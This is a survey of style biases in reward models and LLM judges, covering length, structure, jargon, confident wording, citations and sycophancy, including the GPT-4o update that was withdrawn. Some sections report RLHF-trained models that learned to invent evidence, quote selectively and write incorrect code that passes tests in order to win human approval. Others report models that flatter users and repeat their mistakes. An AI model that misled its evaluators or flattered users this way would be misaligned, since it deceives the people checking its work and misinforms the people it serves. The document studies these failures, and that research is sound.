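### What has to hold for the errors to cancel

Suppose the score is the sum of two parts. Part a depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and part b depends on what the rewriter may change by accident, such as spelling. For an answer that has the feature, the two comparisons are:

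One rewrite: [a(with) + b(original)] − [a(without) + b(first rewrite)]

RATE: [a(with) + b(second rewrite)] − [a(without) + b(first rewrite)]

When an original answer is compared with a single rewrite, the b terms differ whenever the original was less tidy than the rewriter's usual prose. RATE compares two rewrites, so both b terms come from the rewriter. If they are equal on average, they cancel and leave a(with) − a(without), the effect of the feature.

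This requires two assumptions. The first is that accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when adding the feature as when removing it. The second is additivity, meaning that an accidental change has the same value whether or not the feature is present. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, RATE gives the right estimate on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. They present the proof as showing only that imperfect rewrites can work.

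Whether a rewrite adds or removes a feature may well matter in practice. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade ordinary rewrites from 1 to 10. Those that added a feature averaged 9.38, and those that removed one averaged 7.97. This suggests that models are better at adding features than removing them, although a grade for overall quality does not prove that the two kinds of rewrite differed in their accidental changes. If a rewriter leaves some jargon in, for example, the measured effect of jargon will be too small. A more guided rewriting procedure in the same paper raised the average for removals to 9.32.

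Additivity fails if, for example, a reward model penalises a clumsy phrase more in a formal answer than in a casual one. In a study of formality, any clumsiness the rewriter introduces would then lower the formal version's score more, and the second rewrite would not correct for this difference.

### Tests with a known answer

The main test of RATE extends the vowel example to many reviews and varies the share of words with typos. The true effect of starting with a vowel is almost certainly zero at every share. As Reber and colleagues added typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became steadily more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

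In a second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of length. They selected film reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The classifier should respond only to sentiment, but the naive estimate of length's effect grew as the correlation strengthened. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted as the correlation strengthened, while the RATE estimate remained stable.

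For several leading reward models that developers use, the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were also much larger than RATE's. One answer in the data, about the history of shooter games, was written mostly without capital letters and scored 0.117. Rewriting it to be longer raised the score to 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038. Rewriting the longer version to be shorter lowered the score only to 0.147, so RATE's estimate of the length effect for this answer is just 0.007. Most of the gain probably came from tidier writing.

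Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This casts doubt on any estimate that simply compares long answers with short ones, but it does not overturn Chatbot Arena's length coefficients, which come from human votes and an adjusted regression. The correction is also affordable, since rewriting 25,000 reviews and then rewriting them back cost about $60.

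### When the feature is part of the content

A second rewrite cannot help if changing the feature necessarily changes what the answer says. One original answer in Reber and colleagues' data listed what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" prepare students for. GPT-4o made the sentiment negative by writing "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite reversed the sentiment, which restored both the claim and the score. RATE therefore records a large effect of sentiment, although the reward model may have given the lower score only because the statement was false.

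Some answers have no sentiment to reverse. For example, a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, and the original reply was a neutral question about whether the clothes should all be the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question was whether they should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites to catch such cases, but acknowledge that judging rewrite quality is subjective.

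In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out that every edit changes some words as well as the intended feature, and that language models often respond to any change of wording. A model changed its answer on 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when the patient's gender was swapped, and on 14.1% when a sentence was only paraphrased. The first figure alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias. The researchers therefore propose comparing each edit with control paraphrases that change about as many words. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier medical study remained significant, but the method still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

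This objection is strongest against measures that count changes in either direction, such as a flip rate. A judge that is only sensitive to wording in general should favour each version about equally often, so a judge that picks the version with headings on nine pairs out of ten is responding to the headings or to something that regularly comes with them.

### Structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery

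Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewrite procedure to compare reward models and model judges with people. They studied five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with and flattering the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 queries, then rewrote each answer once to add the feature and again to remove it. Adding jargon might turn a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

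Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Paid annotators judged the pairs for four of the features, while the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those queries were about research on language processing and required expertise. The researchers then tested four reward models and three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). All four reward models were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, so their results are not independent.

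Skew is the share of pairs on which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Disagreement (the paper calls it miscalibration) is the share on which the judge and the human majority choose differently. These are the averages for the reward models:

| Feature | Skew | Disagreement with the human majority | Agreement among the three humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 12.6% | 80.7% |
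| Jargon | 47.5% | over 50% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | over 50% | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | below the human rate of about 50% | 40.6% | 74.1% |

The reward models' largest skew is toward structured answers, but people preferred those answers just as often. A counterfactual pair cannot show whether the lists in these answers help readers or merely please them. The paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should print the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, but it keeps readers from checking how the plain versions were made.

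The pattern was reversed for jargon. The reward models had almost no preference either way, while people chose the jargon version on only 20.9% of pairs. If the two sets of choices had been unrelated, the reward models and people would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. They disagreed slightly more often than that, so the reward models gave no useful indication of which version people would prefer.

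Vote data can also obscure how people respond to jargon itself. In a sample of 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs, the preferred answers contained jargon more often than the rejected ones, but people mostly rejected jargon when it was the only intended difference. This is probably because technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany real expertise, which people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators also notice a feature more when the experiment isolates it.

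Vagueness is better described as a fault that some judges overlook than as a nuisance variable. The vague version makes many broad claims, while the instruction for the other version asks for more depth on the most relevant point, so the two differ in substance and a judge is right to prefer the specific one. Formatting may also account for some of the skew, because the reward models prefer structure and, in the paper's own example, the vague answer is a bulleted list while the specific one is in prose. Rewriting twice would not remove this problem, because the rewriter adds bullets when it adds vagueness and removes them when it removes vagueness, which breaks RATE's first assumption. In addition, the human verdicts came from researchers who knew what they were testing.

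For sycophancy, the model judges differed more from people than the reward models did. The model judges preferred the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models' 40.6% disagreement with the human labels is less informative because those labels are so noisy. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people voting at random would average 75%, and the annotators scored 74.1%. Any judge would disagree with random labels about half the time, regardless of how often it prefers flattery. The overall preference rates do not have this problem because they don't depend on knowing which version is better in each pair.

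Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the presence of each feature correlated with an answer being preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model. People strongly liked structure and strongly disliked jargon, and these preferences partly cancel out in the human average. The gap between the two averages is more informative than either number, and it supports the view that reward models rely on these features more than people do.

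### Retraining reward models on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with more counterfactual examples. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. In these new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and sometimes added ordinary Arena examples to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

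The average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was very uneven, however:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
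| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The small rises for structure and sycophancy could be chance, but there is reason to expect them because the method trains a reward model to penalize a feature rather than ignore it. That helps with jargon, which people dislike, but not with structure, which people like and the reward models already rewarded about as much as people did. Adding the feature to preferred and rejected answers equally often would be more neutral.

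Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked nearly as well as training on each separately. Jargon skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%, and the average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the test pairs, largely from the same instructions, so the retrained models may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. Testing them on jargon from other writers would show how much of the improvement remains.

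*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a version of this retraining as a baseline that its own method aims to improve on. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular AI models.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik's study, which found almost no net preference for either slot, also tested formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, writing each answer in markdown and in plain prose with the same content. Five judges compared the two versions, and their score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. A score of 0.76 with no ties would mean choosing markdown 88% of the time.

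In the first version of the paper, the markdown answer always came first, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Soumik later repeated every pair in the opposite order and averaged the results. The averages ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counterfactual pairs therefore need the same controls for order effects as other comparisons, even when the judge shows no preference for either position on identical answers.

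The averages conceal large differences between topics:

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
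| All topics | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Each topic has only 20 verdicts per judge, so one changed verdict can move a score by 0.10, but Claude's range from 0.00 on creative writing to 1.00 on maths is far too wide to be due to chance. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage of lists and headings in technical answers. GPT-4o preferred prose for stories and markdown for facts, so its low average does not mean it was indifferent to formatting.

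The answers in these pairs differ only in presentation, so the scores overstate how often formatting would decide between answers that also differ in content. *DynaCF* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It takes a real pair in which one answer won, rewrites the winner to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, and checks whether a reward model still scores it above the unchanged loser. If the loser now scores higher, the original preference depended on presentation.

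### Prompts that reduced the preference, and prompts that only raised agreement

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Asking the judge for step-by-step analysis before its verdict reduced the markdown preference most consistently, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but both models still strongly favoured markdown.

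Judging each pair in both orders, and counting it as a tie when the two verdicts disagreed, changed the scores by no more than 0.06. A small change is expected because each such tie replaces one vote for markdown and one for prose.

A combined strategy judged each pair in both orders, using step-by-step analysis and a five-criterion rubric. It matched human verdicts best on 400 MT-Bench pairs, raising agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. But it barely changed the preference for markdown, which went from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.40 to 0.35 for Llama and from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude. The rubric may have offset the benefit of step-by-step analysis, because one of its criteria is clarity and a judge could easily score formatted text higher on it.

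Closer agreement with people is therefore poor evidence that a judge has become less sensitive to style. Some of Claude's gain in agreement probably came from calling fewer ties (50 of the 400 pairs, down from 98). Agreement would also be higher if the judge and the people who labelled MT-Bench both preferred markdown.

### Two human baselines that disagree

Soumik calls the judges' preference for markdown a bias because people did not share it to the same degree. The evidence comes from two annotators, one of them Soumik, who compared a sample of 30 pairs. The results exclude a third, the volunteer who always chose "Response 1". One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

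The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs. If they had chosen independently at their own overall rates, they would have agreed on 50%. Soumik concludes that the choice is ambiguous for human readers. That may be right, but two people choosing carelessly would produce the same figure. Soumik's margin of error, 13 points either way, treats the 60 verdicts as independent and cannot account for differences between people. One annotator also knew the hypothesis.

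The judges' results have weaknesses too. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each judge gave one verdict per pair instead of one in each order. If those verdicts came from the original pairs, where markdown was always first, an order effect may have inflated the judges' preference for it. The judges could also call ties, while the annotators never did. When ties are excluded, Llama chose markdown in 22 of 23 pairs (96%, compared with 73% when ties are included), and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same as the human average.

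Bharadwaj and colleagues' annotators preferred the structured version much more often, about nine times out of ten. Some of the difference arises because they took the majority vote of three annotators on each pair. If each person chose the structured version 80% of the time, the majority would choose it on about 90% of pairs. But 80% is still far above 57%. The questions may explain more of the difference, because a fifth of Soumik's asked for creative writing, while Bharadwaj and colleagues used short questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o may also have organised the content better when told to make an answer "more structured".

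Bharadwaj and colleagues' result is the stronger of the two because it rests on about 300 verdicts from paid annotators, who could each judge at most three pairs. It suggests that Soumik's gap between judges and people is too large, at least for questions where a list is a natural answer. Neither study measured whether formatting made the answers more useful. A researcher could test that by giving each person one of the two versions of the passport answer and timing how long they take to find the fee.

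## Confident wording and citations

Confident wording is harder to separate from an answer's substance than formatting is. "You need two photographs" and "I think you need two photographs" give the same advice about a passport, but the second also gives the reader a reason to check. If the model is often wrong about passports, that hedge is useful, and a judge who prefers the first answer just because it sounds more confident is making a mistake.

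### Factual errors that the crowd missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertive writing makes people overlook errors. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that varied the style. One instruction told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, a third to use simple language, and a fourth to use complex language. A fifth version did not specify a style.

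Crowdworkers marked the factual errors in 1,500 answers, with instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers where the model refused the request.

| Style requested | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
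| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones, while the researchers found twice as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones. The crowd found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of their rate in assertive ones. Complex language made little difference to the crowd.

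The percentages from the researchers' careful checks correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, too few to establish that assertive answers were less accurate. There is stronger evidence that the crowd missed more errors in assertive answers. The gap between crowd and researchers was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, which by a rough calculation is a little over twice the standard error. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and could often have guessed the style from the wording.

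The style instructions also changed the content. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, and the models refused 24% of requests in that style, compared with 3.5% without a style instruction. The crowd's figures alone would therefore be weak evidence, because cautious and assertive answers might differ in accuracy. Comparing the crowd with careful checkers on each style mostly solves this problem.

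Hosking and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. This probably overstates the appeal of a confident tone, because annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive.

In a separate experiment on 900 answers, factual errors lowered people's quality ratings much less than refusals did. The ratings reflected the errors more closely when annotators first went through a list of possible errors. Asking human judges to check facts before they choose may therefore help, although the crowd workers in the style experiment were told to check and still missed most of the errors.

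### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If human judges overlook errors, training on their preferences can reward a model for errors that are hard to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.

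In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with one based on human judgements of such arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each argument or ten to judge each program.

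| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

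The models' correctness barely changed. In programming, the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 percentage points, which implies that nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. In one of the reading tests, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from ten students and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

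When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore flaws in the reward signal, not reinforcement learning itself.

The trained models persuaded people mainly through the content of their answers rather than a confident tone. In the reading task, the model learned to invent evidence, quote the passage selectively and argue consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. One wrong answer about academic publishing included made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Evaluators had three minutes, and the passages would take about fifteen minutes to read, so they couldn't check every quotation.

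Programs have even less tone to adjust for. After training, incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. A covariate that counts words such as "certainly" would not capture either effect.

Persuasive content may also explain part of Hosking and colleagues' result, because their instruction for assertive responses asked for persuasive writing and may have encouraged models to invent support. An experiment that isolates tone has to keep the claims the same and change only how certain they sound.

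### Hedges and certainty phrases in tests of model judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how wording that expresses certainty or doubt affects model judges, using a benchmark called EMBER. Its pairwise part has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o inserted phrases of certainty ("very confidently") or doubt ("I'm not sure") into the answers without changing the claims. Five judges then saw each pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of the time they chose the correct answer.

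| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 77.0 | 77.3 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Hedged | Certain | 52.2 | 63.4 | 75.8 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| Certain | Plain | 67.4 | 70.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Plain | Certain | 84.1 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

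Every judge penalised both hedging and phrases expressing certainty, but penalised hedging more. Some of the penalty may be for clumsy writing, since one answer reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". *The Judge Can Debias Itself* uses more natural wording in its test, where a model rewrites a wrong answer as one fluent, authoritative sentence.

GPT-4o's five-point drop, from 93.3% to 88.3%, looks small because one answer in each pair was plainly wrong, so the judge had a strong reason to choose the other. The drop is 0.61 in log-odds. If the same penalty applied between two equally good answers, the hedged one would win only 35% of the time, a deficit of about 106 rating points.

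Hedging can reverse a judge's preference between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers, without changing the information in them, reduced its win rate to 22.8%. On the Elo scale, its lead of 60 points became a deficit of about 212.

EMBER also tests judges on single answers, which they compare with a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, but 73.7% when they contained hedges. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged versions than the plain ones, so the bias is not universal.

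Nine people who did the same task on 100 answers were equally accurate with plain and emphatic wording (87.3% for both) and almost as accurate with hedges (87.0%). This is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' results, because EMBER's annotators only had to compare an answer with the reference, while Hosking's crowdworkers had to find the errors themselves, as arena voters do.

### Evidence from judges of 2026

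Nobody appears to have repeated EMBER's pairwise test on the judges evaluators use in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from automated peer review. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored versions of 504 papers rewritten to vary their hedges and boosters (words that express certainty). Adding boosters to a heavily hedged version lowered its score with all three models. Removing boosters from a confident version significantly changed the score only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the version without them lower.

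Wording about certainty therefore still affects the scores that model judges give in 2026, but more confident wording does not always raise them. Hedged papers may lose points for incoherence, because a sentence that is both emphatic and doubtful is hard to interpret. This result comes from scoring papers, so the size of the hedging penalty when current judges evaluate chat answers is unknown. In EMBER's pairwise test, the strongest judges were the least affected, which suggests that the penalty may have shrunk where one answer is clearly wrong.

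*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that language models tend to shift how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it. Experimenters who use a model to add headings or jargon should therefore check that the rewrite has not also restated a possibility as a fact. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting cancels the shift only if the shift is equal in both directions.

### Citations that do not support the claim

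Citations can also make a claim look well founded, and readers can count them without opening them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 12,652 votes on models that search the web, collected in a separate section of Chatbot Arena between March and May 2025. It adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so one extra unit of this rescaled feature meant 23% higher odds of winning, equivalent to 36 rating points. The coefficient for length was 0.334, or 58 points.

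For about 800 conversations, an automated process based on a language model fetched the cited pages and compared them with the claims they were cited for. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with the votes. Voters apparently gave almost as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one, probably because few opened the links.

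These correlations have other possible explanations. Longer answers usually cite more pages, so both coefficients may include some of the effect of length. "Irrelevant" also covers pages on the right subject from which the model inferred slightly too much, which may still be useful to the reader.

Citation count is probably also a partial mediator. A version of Sonar Pro that retrieved more web content won 63.9% of its battles, compared with 57.6% for a version that retrieved less. Miroyan and colleagues link the higher win rate to the larger number of citations, but the extra material may also have improved the answers.

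An evaluator can sometimes hide citations instead of adjusting for them. When Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary text arena, they turned off inline citations so they would not sway votes. The version with search won 143 battles, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties. Hiding citations makes sense when the question is whether searching improves the text, but it would be unfair in a test of whether users can verify an answer.

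Unlike the voters, model judges do not necessarily prefer answers with citations. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one answer in each of 150 pairs. The table shows how much this changed the share of verdicts for that answer, in percentage points.

| Judge | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
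|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the fake citations, while GPT-4o and all five judges from 2026 penalised them. The penalty may be good judgement, because an answer with an invented source deserves to lose credit. One of the fake quotations, for example, is a comment about a bird leaving its nest, attributed to Nelson Mandela. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the newer judges are biased against citations in general.

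Testing fake citations on both the better and the worse answer also guards against a misleading result, because a judge that dislikes all citations will look more accurate if they appear only on the worse answer. The effect reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later judges, so an evaluator can't assume that a bias measured on an old judge still applies to a new one.

### Confidence relative to accuracy

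An arena could try to treat confidence like length, by measuring it in every answer and adding it to the regression. The measurement is feasible, since *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models rate from 0 to 100 how confident a sentence sounds, using only its wording and not their own knowledge of the subject.

Confident wording is justified when a model is usually right, and voters may favour such a model because they notice that its answers are correct. If the regression includes confidence but not accuracy, the confidence coefficient picks up part of the effect of accuracy, just as the coefficient for lists picked up part of the effect of length on Chatbot Arena. The adjustment would then lower an accurate model's score for confidence that its accuracy justifies.

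The nuisance variable is confidence beyond what the model's accuracy justifies. This excess is c − p, where c is the confidence an answer expresses, from 0 to 1, and p is the model's chance of being right on questions of that kind. A single answer is either right or wrong, so an evaluator has to check many answers to estimate p.

The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, makes the comparison over many answers. It averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions:

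Always certain: 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0)² = 0.40

Always 60% confident: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when c equals p, so a model can't improve its expected score by bluffing or by hedging everything.

This calculation requires ground truth, which ordinary arena votes don't provide and many open-ended prompts don't have. Even when there are facts to check, voters are a poor source of ground truth. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers reported errors in 2% of assertive answers, while careful checkers found errors in 25%.

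Even with ground truth, the regression would have to include accuracy to estimate the effect of confidence separately. Ranking models on β alone, as Arena does, would then remove the effect of accuracy along with that of every other covariate. The evaluator would have to add the accuracy effect back and remove only the effect of unjustified confidence.

Arena, SEAL Showdown and Compar:IA have not published any adjustment that measures confidence relative to accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues likewise leave measures of factuality to future work. A benchmark can measure confidence relative to accuracy directly, but only on questions with an answer key, and a model whose confidence matches its accuracy on trivia may still give confident wrong answers about a lease.

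A more modest option is to measure how easily confidence sways a given group of judges. An evaluator could show them pairs of responses to questions with known answers, with the more confident response right in half the pairs and wrong in the other half. If the judges pick the right response much less often when the wrong one sounds more confident, readers should be wary of small leads for models that usually sound confident.

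## Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Confidence usually shows in an answer's wording, but flattery is harder to detect because it often depends on what the user already believes. Researchers call it sycophancy, which includes praising users, agreeing with their opinions and leaving their mistakes uncorrected. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 after users in a small trial responded well to it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering.

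### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI uses several reward signals in its reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

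Before the release, OpenAI tested the model in several ways:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- An A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users. In such tests OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results suggested that these users liked the model.
- Expert testers spent time chatting with it. Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

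OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The testers were uneasy about the model, but the results were good, and OpenAI launched it because the trial users had liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

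OpenAI had therefore used user approval twice, first as a training signal and then as the main argument for release. If users reward flattery, a trial that measures how much they like a model cannot reveal that training has made it more flattering. OpenAI did not publish figures from the A/B test or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown. The trial users may also have liked other things about the update.

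In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if people come to dislike flattery over time. The changes in the second account depend less on users' approval. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

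### Preference labels that reward agreement

Researchers at Anthropic had already found signs of the same problem in preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had judged for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

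P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of the preferences in held-out pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data (72%).

A single feature could change an answer's chance of winning by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The labels also rewarded truthfulness, so they did not favour agreement regardless of truth.

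The weight on matching the user probably overstates the reward for flattery, because GPT-4's instructions grouped the user's preferences with their beliefs. If a user mentions being vegetarian, an answer with vegetarian recipes matches their preferences and is also better. The regression can't separate this kind of match from agreement with a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agrees with the user.

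The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the false paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers also compared each explained correction with the false paragraph. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

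The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for flattery because it comes from comparing one short sentence with a full paragraph that the researchers had selected from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Length and detail could explain most of the result. The 45% figure is more informative because both replies give reasons. The crowd workers' results measure something different, how well people recognise a persuasive falsehood, because the workers did not hold the misconceptions and were not allowed to look anything up. A user who already believed the falsehood might well have chosen it more often.

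Using such a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

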